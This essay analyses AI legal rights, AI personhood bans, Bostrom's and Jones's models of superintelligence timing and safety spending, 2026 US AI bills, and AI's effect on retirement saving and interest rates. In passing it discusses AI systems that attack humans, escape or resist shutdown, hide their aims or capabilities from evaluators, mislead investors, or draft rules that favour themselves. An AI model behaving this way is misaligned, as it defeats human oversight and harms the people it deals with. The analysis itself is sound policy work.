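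### If AI systems lawfully come to own most things

An AI could become dominant without attacking anyone. Suppose, in an invented example, that AI systems start with 0.1% of the world's wealth and double it every year, while human wealth grows by 10% a year. The AI systems would own more than half of all wealth in the twelfth year. By then, people would be about three times as rich as at the start, and nobody would have broken a contract. A 4% yearly tax on AI wealth, like the one in Korinek and Lockwood's simplest model, would delay this by only about a year.

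Salib and Goldstein mainly consider whether an AI would use its wealth to attack humans. They argue that rights would make little difference for weak systems, which humans could still control, or for overwhelmingly strong ones, which wouldn't need them. They think a system between these extremes would attack almost at once if it had no rights, so the worst that rights could do is delay the war and make it more harmful to humans. The duties are meant to prevent that outcome, and an AI with property has something to lose by breaking them.

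This answer relies heavily on the prediction that war is nearly certain without rights. A person who thinks companies will probably catch a misaligned system early, or that alignment may work, has less to gain from the rights and should worry more about the wealth they would transfer to AI systems. The answer also barely addresses a peaceful loss of control, in which people grow richer but own a shrinking part of the economy and slowly lose influence over how it is run. Governments could tax AI systems much more heavily, but Salib and Goldstein point out that extreme taxes would make the rights worthless and remove the reason for peace.

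Rights would have a different effect if alignment succeeded. An AI that obeyed its developer would spend its money as the developer wished, so the developer would control the property without legally owning it. The AI's rights would then do nothing to prevent concentrated abundance, and they might help the developer avoid taxes and lawsuits.

### AI agents in the legal system without formal rights

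Refusing AI systems these rights would not keep them out of the legal system. Kolt describes a start-up whose founder hands the work to AI agents, which research the market, build a prototype and write a pitch to investors. The agents may break a website's terms, infringe a patent or mislead an investor along the way. No court can hold them liable, but Kolt calls them "de facto" subjects of law because they can still follow the law or break it.

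The same agents will use the law when they buy data or negotiate a licence. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths*, notes that the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an American model law, already recognises contracts that software makes. It treats the software as its user's tool. AI can therefore trade under current law, but its user keeps the proceeds, which Salib and Goldstein want to change. Agents may also hire people for tasks that only a legal person can perform, and Kolt reports that several websites already offer people for this purpose.

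AI systems have also begun to help write the law. A Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and some American judges use it for research and drafting opinions. Anthropic has credited several Claude models with helping to write the "constitution" that guides Claude's behaviour. Kolt worries that an agent could draft lenient rules for transactions it takes part in. Since most agents will probably run on a handful of models, one model's bias could affect a statute, its enforcement and the judgment in a case about it.

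He warns that private-law rights could make this worse, because companies have used their own legal status to shape the law in their favour. He is more interested in designing AI systems that treat the law as binding even when nobody is watching. That would avoid the need to bargain with them, but he admits that nobody yet knows whether researchers can do it.

### What the law says now

The law already treats some non-humans as legal persons, including companies and, in New Zealand, a river. Chesterman concludes that most countries could give AI systems this status, but that none has to and none should for now. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which might own nothing. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by requiring the AI to hold insurance and keeping the manufacturer liable too, but the manufacturer would then gain less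 from the car's legal status.

Several American states have banned personhood for AI. Idaho's 2022 statute, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, denies it to AI along with "environmental elements", animals and inanimate objects. According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have also enacted bans, and legislators have introduced related bills in a total of twelve states. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* describes bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin that would also stop AI from owning property or holding corporate office and declare it non-sentient.

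More states may follow. In September 2026 a Kentucky legislator proposed a law under which AI could not be considered a person or used as a shield from criminal liability, according to James (2026) in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*. Oklahoma's House passed a ban on AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March. The ban's sponsor told reporters that AI should have no more rights than a hammer, according to Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. But most of the state's AI bills stalled that session, Eger (2026) reports in *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*.

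In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), Tony Rost objects that none of these laws has an expiry clause. He suggests adding one that takes effect after ten years, or a trigger clause that would force legislators to review a ban if a body such as the National Academies found that the science of AI minds had materially changed. He exaggerates when he says the laws close the question permanently, since a legislature can repeal them by an ordinary vote. A review every ten years may also be too slow on current forecasts. Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on what AI systems can do, so a trigger tied to evidence about consciousness might never take effect even if their case for rights became urgent.

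### Granting the rights in time, and taking them back

Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights before AI systems become dangerous, and preferably as soon as the systems can use them to their own benefit. An AI given them earlier might make foolish bargains, and courts generally refuse to enforce children's contracts for the same reason. They think an early grant would be convincing evidence that humans mean to cooperate, because humans would be sharing the proceeds with an AI they could simply have exploited.

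They see little risk in acting too early, because humans would quickly unite to withdraw the rights if AI systems did something terrifying. But this weakens the main argument, because an AI has less reason to trust humans if they can easily withdraw its rights. The law could allow withdrawal only from a system that had committed a serious offence, just as it imprisons a thief without abolishing everyone's property. After a frightening attack, though, voters might not distinguish between the guilty system and the others.

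A trigger clause, which would grant rights only once a set condition was met, would avoid the drawbacks of granting them in an ordinary future where AI stays under control. The condition should not be that an AI escapes or resists shutdown, because the clause would then reward the behaviour it was meant to prevent. Independent evaluators could instead test whether a system was able to run and pay for itself without human help. An AI that wanted the rights would then have a reason to reveal its abilities. Its developer would have a reason to hide them, since it would lose the system's earnings, and might delete the system before the test. Legislators could also repeal the clause as soon as a system came close to passing, so the AI would have to trust them before it had any rights.

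Developers could try a more limited arrangement without any new law. Chesterman mentions the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave could manage although the master legally owned it. A company could similarly set aside computing time for an AI to direct, and publish a record of whether the company kept its promises. The AI would have much weaker assurance than a right enforceable in court, because the company could end the experiment at any time. But the experiment would show whether AI systems value computing time and behave differently to get it, which legislators would need to know before granting rights that might be hard to take back.

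## How fast to build superintelligence and how much to spend on safety

Salib and Goldstein want humans to make peace with dangerous AI systems once such systems exist. Governments could also delay the systems, or pay for research that makes them safer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, want a treaty that bans advanced AI and research into better algorithms for it. Most people who worry about catastrophe put the chance much lower, so they have to weigh the danger against the harm of delay. During a delay, people die of diseases that superintelligence might have cured, and poor people stay poor. Bostrom and the economist Charles Jones have each calculated how high a risk of catastrophe the benefits of superintelligence could justify. Their answers range from about 2% to 97%, depending mostly on how much longer superintelligence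 would let people live.

### Wealth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth from 2% a year to 10% but might kill everyone. How much risk to take depends on how much people gain from getting richer. Jones uses a utility function, which assigns a number *u* to a year in which someone consumes an amount *c*:

*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*¹⁻ᵞ ÷ (1 − *γ*)

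Being dead counts as zero, and the constant *ū* is added so that being alive counts as more than zero. *γ* (gamma) sets how fast extra consumption loses its value. When *γ* is 1, the formula becomes *ū* + log *c*, known as log utility, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility however rich someone already is. When *γ* is 2, it becomes *ū* − 1/*c*, which never rises above *ū* however much consumption grows.

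Jones takes a year of an American's life to be worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. If today's consumption is 1, a year of life is worth 6. Under log utility, making everyone 55 times richer raises that to 10. When *γ* is 2, *ū* has to be 7 for a year at today's consumption to be worth 6, so even infinite wealth raises the value of a year only to 7.

In the first version of the model, society can run the AI for as long as it likes. Each year of running it raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Society should therefore stop once a year of life is worth more than ten years' consumption. Under log utility, it should run the AI for 40 years, by which time living standards have risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction is 33%. When *γ* is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the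 total risk is 4%. If the risk is 2% a year, society should never switch the AI on, whatever *γ* is.

In the second version, society faces the whole risk at once, when it switches the AI on. Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking:

| *γ* | 10% growth | Infinite wealth at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
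| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite wealth would take people from 6 to 7, which would justify a one-in-seven chance of death, about 14%, if incomes would otherwise stay the same. But people would get richer anyway at 2% a year, and with the discounting Jones uses, this growth already delivers half of the possible gain. The AI adds only the other half, so it justifies half the risk, or 7.1%.

Longer lives have a much larger effect because extra years do not lose value the way extra wealth does. Jones supposes that AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and he counts each year as worth 1% less than the one before. The shorter life is then worth 50 years today and the longer one about 67. Someone with no interest in money would accept up to a 25% chance of death for the longer life, since three-quarters of 67 is about 50.

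The case for taking large risks therefore depends on medicine. Jones finds log utility unappealing here, because it would justify almost any gamble for infinite wealth, and economists often use higher values of *γ*. With those values, cheap goods alone justify a risk of a few per cent at most. Poor people have more to gain from wealth and should be more willing to gamble than rich people, but a single launch would expose both groups to the same risk.

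Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because an endless future is at stake. If it also halves death rates, the acceptable risk in one of Jones's examples rises above 90%, because every later generation would live longer too. Jones gets this result by assuming a planner who treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people would disagree, and they seem right, since survivors can have children and rebuild.

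### Superintelligence as risky surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares AI development to heart surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as some critics do. A patient with advanced heart disease might die on the operating table, but the disease will kill him without the operation. Likewise, about 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within about a century unless medicine improves enormously.

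His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes, medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

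(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

### How long to wait for safer systems

Few people would choose between launching today and never. In Bostrom's next model, safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage every year, while people go on dying as they do now. The world should wait until the benefit of another year's research no longer exceeds the cost in deaths. In years, the best delay is

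*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

Here *p* is the risk today and *r* is the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before superintelligence and *m*₁ after a successful launch. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, from 20% to 18% in the first year, which makes *r* about 0.105. Suppose also that *m*₀ is 1/40, or 0.025, and *m*₁ is 1/1,400, or 0.0007. The expression in brackets is then 1.073, and the best delay is 0.67 years, or about eight months.

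The same answer follows without logarithms. At first, research removes about 2.1 percentage points of risk a year, and each point is worth 14 years of life (1% of 1,400), so a year of delay gains people about 29 years on average. But 2.5% of people die each year, and each person who dies loses an 80% chance of 1,400 more years. The average loss across everyone is 28 years, or 27 after counting the year people live while they wait. The gain is slightly larger than the loss, so it is worth waiting. As the risk falls, further research removes less of it, and after eight months the gain and the loss are equal.

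The first three columns of results below are Bostrom's. The last column follows from his formula and gives the level of risk at which waiting stops being worthwhile.

| Yearly fall in risk | Wait if risk is 5% | Wait if risk is 20% | Wait if risk is 50% | Launch once risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 69% |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
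| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1% |

The last column implies that the less safety research achieves, the more danger people should accept, just as a dying patient has no reason to postpone an operation if surgeons are not improving. If safety research cut the risk by 50% a year instead of 10%, it would be worth waiting 2.6 years, and the risk at launch would be 3.4% instead of 19%.

The best delay of eight months changes considerably when Bostrom adds complications. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best delay becomes 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, they should launch immediately. If they are also reluctant to risk the years they already have, they should wait about 13 months. No complication overturns the general pattern, but the model is too sensitive to its assumptions for a government to use it to set a date.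 Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

### Moving quickly, then pausing briefly

Bostrom's more elaborate model separates the time before anyone can build AGI from the time between building it and releasing it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI is built, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help with the research. In the model, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three to four months, then at 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that.

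In one of Bostrom's scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk would be 20% if it could be launched today. Research before AGI lowers the risk by 10% a year. The best plan is then to pause for less than four months once AGI arrives. But if the world could skip the five years, the best plan would be to build AGI at once and pause for 1.3 years before launching it, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". On the model's assumptions, the launch would then come four years earlier than on the slower schedule, with a risk of about 10.5% instead of 8%.

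The advice to hurry depends heavily on a guess that AGI's arrival will bring a burst of progress. Researchers might learn very little from a system that is cleverer than they are and hides its aims. The pause also has to happen when companies have the most to gain from releasing their product. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is at most a few months ahead. It could perhaps pause alone for four months, but hardly for 1.3 years.

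Bostrom also models safety tests that give an uncertain pass or fail. The best plan is then a rule for responding to results instead of a fixed date. In the same scenario, but with the risk unknown until testing starts, the average pause lengthens from 1.5 years to 3, and the average risk at launch falls from 15% to 11.5%. He adds that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

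### People who are not yet alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. This surprised many readers, because in 2003 he had argued that even a very long delay could be right if it made human survival more likely. He posted the paper on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. There, the researcher Jan Kulveit objected that besides extra years for themselves, people now alive want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Another reader pointed out that by Bostrom's reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked humanity's survival for a slim chance of immortality.

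Bostrom replied that he does not endorse this view as the whole of ethics. He thinks it is best to analyze a complicated moral question one part at a time, and he left the analysis that includes future people for later work. He also observed that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now.

That is a fair defence of writing the paper, but he left out future generations, and including them greatly changes the answer. Another reader recalculated the eight-month example for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. They would wait 11 years, by which time the risk would be about 6%, and would still expect to live another thousand years.

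Someone who cares only about human survival should wait longer still. Suppose other dangers, such as nuclear war, have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year (an invented figure). Delay is then worthwhile as long as it removes more AI risk than it adds from these other dangers. If the AI risk starts at 20% and research cuts it by 10% a year, that means waiting 29 years, until the risk falls below 1%. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, makes a similar comparison and finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He warns that it would be rational for selfish developers to accept more risk, so better safety techniques might encourage them to launch sooner.

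In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way to disown conclusions that politicians may take literally. He also objects that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. In the LessWrong discussion, Bostrom pointed out that a surgical patient makes the final decision, and that calculating the odds can help whoever has to choose. But a patient risks only his own life, while a company that launched superintelligence would risk the lives of eight billion people, most of whom it had not asked.

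### Longer lives without superintelligence

Far fewer people would die during a pause if ordinary medicine could slow ageing. In one variation, Bostrom supposes that death rates drop to those of a 20-year-old as soon as AGI exists, before anyone releases it widely. In the scenario with AGI five years away, the best pause then grows from under four months to 1.3 years if the initial risk is 20%, and from 1.3 years to six years if it is 50%. A reader complained that Bostrom treats this as a side calculation and never estimates how likely it is, although he estimates almost everything else in detail.

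Bostrom agreed that better longevity medicine would justify a slower pace. He thinks progress in that field has been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He counts this as another reason to pause late instead of early. Some readers suggested cryonics, in which a company freezes people's bodies after death in the hope that someone can revive them later. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance the technique already works, but almost nobody signs up for it.

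The slow pace of clinical trials supports him on this point. It also casts some doubt on his other assumption, that a successful launch would lower death rates at once. But even a ten-year wait for the treatments would lengthen the best delay in the eight-month example by only about a month, because the wait would follow the launch whenever the launch happened.

A more damaging possibility is that most people would never get the treatments. Suppose only a tenth of the world's population gets them, as might happen under concentrated abundance. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and launching would still raise the average for any risk below 77%. Yet nine people in ten would face the danger without gaining any extra years. Bostrom's case for speed is therefore much stronger if governments have already settled how to share the benefits.

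### Gambles that few people would accept

Bostrom says in a footnote that his probability of doom can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch would kill. One reader took this literally and argued that if a 97% chance of extinction is worth taking for 1,400 years of life, then so is a launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each. Nearly everyone would call such a launch monstrous, yet it is better than the original gamble in one respect, because the survivors could carry on the human race.

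Bostrom replied that the simple calculation shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He also said that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that the lottery leaves survivors and victims with very unequal lives. His first point is correct, and his later models do lead to more cautious recommendations. But these still include launching at a risk of about 19% in the eight-month example, where the reader's comparison also applies. The distinction between killing people and allowing technology to advance is also doubtful when a company deliberately launches a system it knows may kill everyone.

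Bostrom recognises that large gambles seem wrong even to selfish people. Hardly anyone would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining years and dying today. He allows for this by making later years count for slightly less. His estimates of how much less come from studies of health choices, in which nobody was choosing between 40 years and 1,400.

### What it is worth to avoid a 1% risk

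Governments can also reduce the danger by paying for safety research, and economists have a standard way to decide how much to spend. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It measures what people pay for small reductions in danger, not what a particular person is worth. American agencies use figures of around $10 million or more for decisions such as whether a road-safety rule is worth its cost.

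In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that someone will build advanced AI and values a life at $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year of American output (about $85,000 a person). If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, people should be willing to pay 5–10% of their income every year to remove it entirely. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

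Jones compares this with Covid-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3% of the people it infected. In response, Americans gave up nearly 4% of gross domestic product (GDP), the country's total output, mostly by staying at home and closing businesses. A 1% risk from AI would be about three times as deadly. Jones admits that the pandemic was short and that nobody has shown 4% was the right amount to give up. Another difference is that people knew staying apart would slow the virus, but it is unknown how much safety a billion dollars of alignment research buys.

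To allow for this, Jones ran his model ten million times with different assumptions. He varied the risk from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from none to all, and the effectiveness of that spending from useless to excellent. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year, about $330 billion in the United States, was worthwhile in 65% of the runs, and the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. In 33% of the runs the best amount was zero, because the risk was tiny or the spending achieved too little.

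### How effective the spending would have to be

These amounts look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. In his central case, the risk is 1% and money can remove at most half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter. He concludes that people should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. That would cost about $134,000 per person over the decade, but at $10 million a life, the reduction is worth only about $33,000 per person.

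This appears to be because the model counts one year of lost consumption, although the spending lasts for ten. If the model counted all ten years and nothing else changed, selfish people should spend nothing in the central case or in most of the random runs. Spending would become worthwhile at a risk of about 2.4%. At a 5% risk, which Jones reports as roughly the median answer in a large survey of AI researchers, the best amount would be about 8% of GDP a year. At a 1% risk, it would be about 5% for people who also care about one future generation as much as Jones assumes in a variant of his model.

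A simpler test needs no model. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 a person, so it is worthwhile if it lowers everyone's risk of death by at least 0.085 percentage points. That is about a twelfth of a 1% risk, or a sixtieth of a 5% risk. A government unsure whether research can achieve this could start with far less than $330 billion and spend more if the early work succeeds. The first few billion would probably achieve the most, because researchers would begin with the most promising projects.

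Safety spending is also easier to reverse than a launch or a ban. In an ordinary future, the government would have wasted some money, though part of the research would probably have made everyday AI products more reliable. Jones suggests taxing AI chips to fund the research. The tax would also slow development slightly, which Bostrom would consider a drawback before AGI arrives and Häggström would consider a benefit.

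### The bills of late 2026

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in Transformer, a publication on AI policy. None had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Stronger state laws would stay in force.

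Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least demanding, since it sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That resembles the pause Bostrom recommends between building a system and releasing it widely. But if approval is needed only for release, a company could use a dangerous system internally for months beforehand, perhaps to build a stronger one.

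The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would go further. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful about accidents they could pay for, but it does little to prevent extinction, since nobody would be left to sue. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow.

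The main attraction of this power under uncertainty is that it would let the government impose limits later without imposing any now. In an ordinary future, regulators might never use the power, and the country would have paid only for the evaluators and some paperwork. If a company's systems suddenly began to improve several times faster, the government could act without waiting for Congress to write a law. However, most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it became law. Even if Congress had passed it in December 2026, those measures would have begun in mid-2028, after the date by which the AI Futures Project expects superhuman AI researchers.

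### The case against a legal speed limit

Bostrom does not discuss these bills, but he lists many ways a pause could do harm, and several also apply to a speed limit. If the government slows development too early and nothing bad happens, voters may refuse to accept a pause later, when it would help more. Companies might spend time on paperwork that does not improve safety. Work could move to less scrupulous countries or, if the law exempts them, into military programmes with less public scrutiny. Chips and algorithms would keep improving while the limit was in force, so capabilities might jump when it ended.

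Based on his models, he also objects that a limit on the growth of capabilities could easily slow development at the wrong time. He wants to move quickly before AGI and slowly just after it, but a limit could delay AGI and then expire before the dangerous period. Someone who gives more weight to future people would worry less about this, since a slow approach to AGI also gives safety researchers time.

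Regulators would also have to measure the growth they were limiting. A company can make a model look weaker by holding back its best results, and a model can improve a lot at writing software but hardly at all at biology. A limit on the computing power used in training would be easier to check, but developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. Bostrom thinks rules that allow development only when it meets safety standards may in theory be better than a ban, but he doubts that officials could write precise enough criteria.

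He also fears that a temporary halt could become permanent. The people in charge might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer, while old and sick people died. A strong enforcement agency could also become oppressive, and a president who controlled it might slow one company to help another. Congress could reduce both dangers by making every limit expire after six months and letting courts review the evidence.

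An American limit would bind only American developers, so its effect would depend on how close their foreign rivals were. If Chinese companies were a year behind, the United States could pause for several months and still be ahead. If they were level, a pause would do little good unless both countries joined it. Bostrom sees some hope for a short, agreed halt to large training runs, with inspectors checking that each country's biggest data centres are idle. Each side could see within days whether the other was complying, which would not be possible with a promise to share future power.

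## Whether to stop saving for retirement

Most people have no say in how fast companies build superintelligence, but they still have to decide whether to save for retirement. In January 2026 Elon Musk told them not to "worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years", because "it won't matter". *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he expects AI to surpass the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, and robots eventually to outnumber people. He thinks everyone could then have whatever they wanted, including better medical care than anyone can buy today, whether or not they had saved.

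Musk's advice is safe only if abundance arrives, and is shared, by the time people need money to retire on. Someone who is 47 now and stops saving will be 67 in 2046. If by then AI has enriched a few companies and made her job obsolete, she will have no wages and little savings, and will depend on the "universal high income" Musk has promised.

The columnist Allison Schrager considered several possible futures for AI in a Bloomberg article that Advisor Perspectives republished. If AI turns out like railways or electricity, share prices will rise, but not enough to make up for how little Americans save. If the data centres never pay off, share prices could stay low for years while the government collects less tax to pay for pensions. If AI cures cancer, she argues, people will live longer and need money for more years. Carers' wages will probably rise too, since old people will still want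 human company. Musk would be right if AI killed everyone, but she doesn't think anyone should plan their retirement around that possibility.

Schrager is least convincing about the best case, in which machines make nearly everything and governments share the proceeds. A retired person could then live well on a public payment, and would need savings only for things that stayed scarce, such as a human carer or a house by the sea. Her better point is that people save because they don't know what will happen, which is a reason to save something but doesn't tell anyone how much.

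### The case for spending a little more

Some people who expect AGI within about ten years make a more careful argument than Musk's. If AI goes well, everyone will be so much richer that a dollar saved for 2050 will add very little to anyone's life. If it goes badly, the saver will be dead, and would have got more from the money by spending it earlier, for example on a family trip to Italy. They conclude that people in their thirties or younger should usually spend a dollar today rather than keep it until after 2050, though they should still have an emergency fund and avoid credit card debt.

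This is the "either way" argument with a milder conclusion, and it still leaves out the ordinary future and concentrated abundance. In an invented example, a dollar spent today is worth 1. A saved dollar is also worth 1 in an ordinary future, where investment returns roughly make up for the wait, but it is worth 3 in concentrated abundance, because wages have collapsed and savings may be a person's only income.

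| Future | Worth of a saved dollar | First person's chances | Second person's chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0 | 10% | 10% |
| Shared abundance | 0.1 | 30% | 45% |
| Concentrated abundance | 3 | 20% | 5% |
| Ordinary future | 1 | 40% | 40% |
| **Expected worth** | | **1.03** | **0.595** |

The first person should save the dollar and the second should spend it. They agree about the risk of catastrophe and the chance that life goes on much as before, and disagree only about who will get the wealth. If those two probabilities stay the same, saving is better whenever concentrated abundance is more than about 19% likely.

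The risk of extinction affects the value of saving much less than one might expect. Moving ten percentage points of probability from shared abundance to catastrophe lowers the value of a saved dollar by only 0.01, because the dollar is nearly useless in both, while moving them to concentrated abundance raises it by 0.29.

### If savings multiply

A saved dollar might be worth far more than 3 to someone who invests it. Suppose $1,000 in shares became $1 million by 2040, and money could then buy things that nobody can buy today, such as an extra century of healthy life. Few people would do better by spending the $1,000 on a holiday now. Even with the second person's chances, a saved dollar would need to be worth only about 11 in concentrated abundance for saving to break even. Like a public stake in AI companies, shares would pay most under concentrated abundance, but in an ordinary future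 a crash could wipe out much of the money.

The usual reply is that such a fortune depends on a narrow range of outcomes. Power must be concentrated enough that people without savings get almost nothing, but not so concentrated that the richest can take what small investors own. A person with $100,000 in shares has little hope of defending them against someone with $100 billion who controls the government.

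That reply works well against people who hope to buy a fraction of a galaxy, but less well against someone who wants to pay the rent for a few years after losing her job, while politicians argue about what to do. Savings may be most useful in that period, particularly in countries with no large AI companies to tax, where any basic income would probably be small.

### Plans that also work in an ordinary future

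Mowshowitz thinks AI may well kill everyone, but in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* he tells readers to keep saving most of what they otherwise would. An ordinary future could still happen, and people who are unprepared for it will worry about it now. He writes that living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a day or a week, but not for years. Even the shortest forecasts he has seen leave enough time for the bills to arrive. Savings would also be useful in many strange futures, because they let people change plans quickly. He does suggest doing the most important things on a bucket list early.

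His advice holds up even for the second person in the example, because the value of 0.595 applies only to the next dollar she saves. If she saves less and spends more, each extra dollar she spends brings her less pleasure, and each dollar she still saves matters more because in an ordinary future she would use it for food instead of cruises. Spending and saving another dollar will probably become equally worthwhile long before she stops saving altogether.

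### How expectations about AI should affect interest rates

If many investors believed either Musk or Yudkowsky, it should be visible in the price of borrowing. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, point out that people who expect to be rich soon have little reason to save, and so do people who expect to be dead. When people save less, borrowers have to offer them more. Both expectations should therefore raise the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation. The simplest version of the theory is

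*r* = *ρ* + *g* ÷ *σ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person. *ρ* (rho) measures how much less people value next year than this year, and it rises with the risk of extinction. *σ* (sigma) measures how willing people are to shift spending from one year to another.

Chow and colleagues set *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1. If people expect growth of 1% a year, the real rate is 1% + 1% = 2%. If they expect AI to raise growth to 30%, the rate is 31%. If they expect growth to stay at 1% but see an added 5% chance of extinction every year, *ρ* rises to about 6% and the real rate to about 7%.

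To test the link with growth, they compared real rates on ten-year government bonds from many countries with professional forecasters' growth expectations. When forecasters expected one percentage point more growth, real rates were roughly half a point higher on average. At that ratio, 30% growth would still push the rate to about 17%. But expected growth explained at most about a quarter of the variation in rates, and often only a hundredth. Forecasters didn't expect growth close to 30% in any of these countries, so the result may not hold at that level.

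### Real rates in late 2026

The American government sells bonds whose payments rise with inflation, so their yields directly measure real interest rates. On 2 December 2026 the ten-year real yield was 2.91%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). An auction of thirty-year bonds in August produced a real yield of 2.973%, the highest in nearly 25 years, according to TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026).

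Under Chow and colleagues' assumptions, a rate of 2.91% fits expected growth of about 1.9% a year. Halperin drew a similar conclusion in March, when the thirty-year real rate was 2.75%. He said in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) that markets were not predicting 30% growth in the next ten years, or perhaps even the next twenty. He added that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected 5% growth, which would itself be astounding.

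Present interest rates do not rule out a modest chance of an extreme outcome, either. Suppose investors normally want a real return of 2%, but believe there is a 10% chance that money will be useless to them in ten years, because they will either be dead or already have everything they need. They will want about 3%, which is close to the present rate. If they think the chance is 50%, they will want about 9%. Present rates therefore conflict with the view that AI will probably transform or end human life within a decade, but are consistent with a 10% chance that it will.

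Most of this year's rise in yields also has more ordinary explanations. TipsWatch attributes it mainly to inflation caused by the war in Iran, along with heavy borrowing by governments and companies. EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026) reports that, in three models, expectations about short-term rates account for much of the increase in ten-year yields. Strategists at the bank ING think AI accounts for about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields, mostly because investors expect more growth, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026).

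AI companies add to the rise by selling bonds to pay for data centres, as Robertson (2026) describes in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*. Their borrowing shows that they expect large profits, but it raises rates even if nobody else shares their optimism.

High interest rates make saving more worthwhile. At 2.97% a year after inflation, a dollar lent to the American government for thirty years grows to about $2.40 in today's money. That is an unusually high return for savers who doubt both Musk and Yudkowsky.

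### Why markets may be a poor guide

Chow and colleagues first argued in 2023 that low interest rates meant either that transformative AI was decades away or that markets were badly wrong. Investors usually correct such mistakes because doing so is profitable, but nobody can profit from correctly predicting extinction once it happens. Someone who expects extinction can borrow and spend beforehand, but she gains only a few good years, and she still owes the money if she is wrong about the date.

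The theory also assumes that an extra dollar matters less to richer people. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Growth can bring new products as well as more of the old ones. If a dollar in 2045 could help pay for a treatment that reverses ageing, people might save more as AI improved, and interest rates would fall. Uncertainty can have the same effect, since people who cannot tell whether AI will make them rich or unemployed may save more as a precaution.

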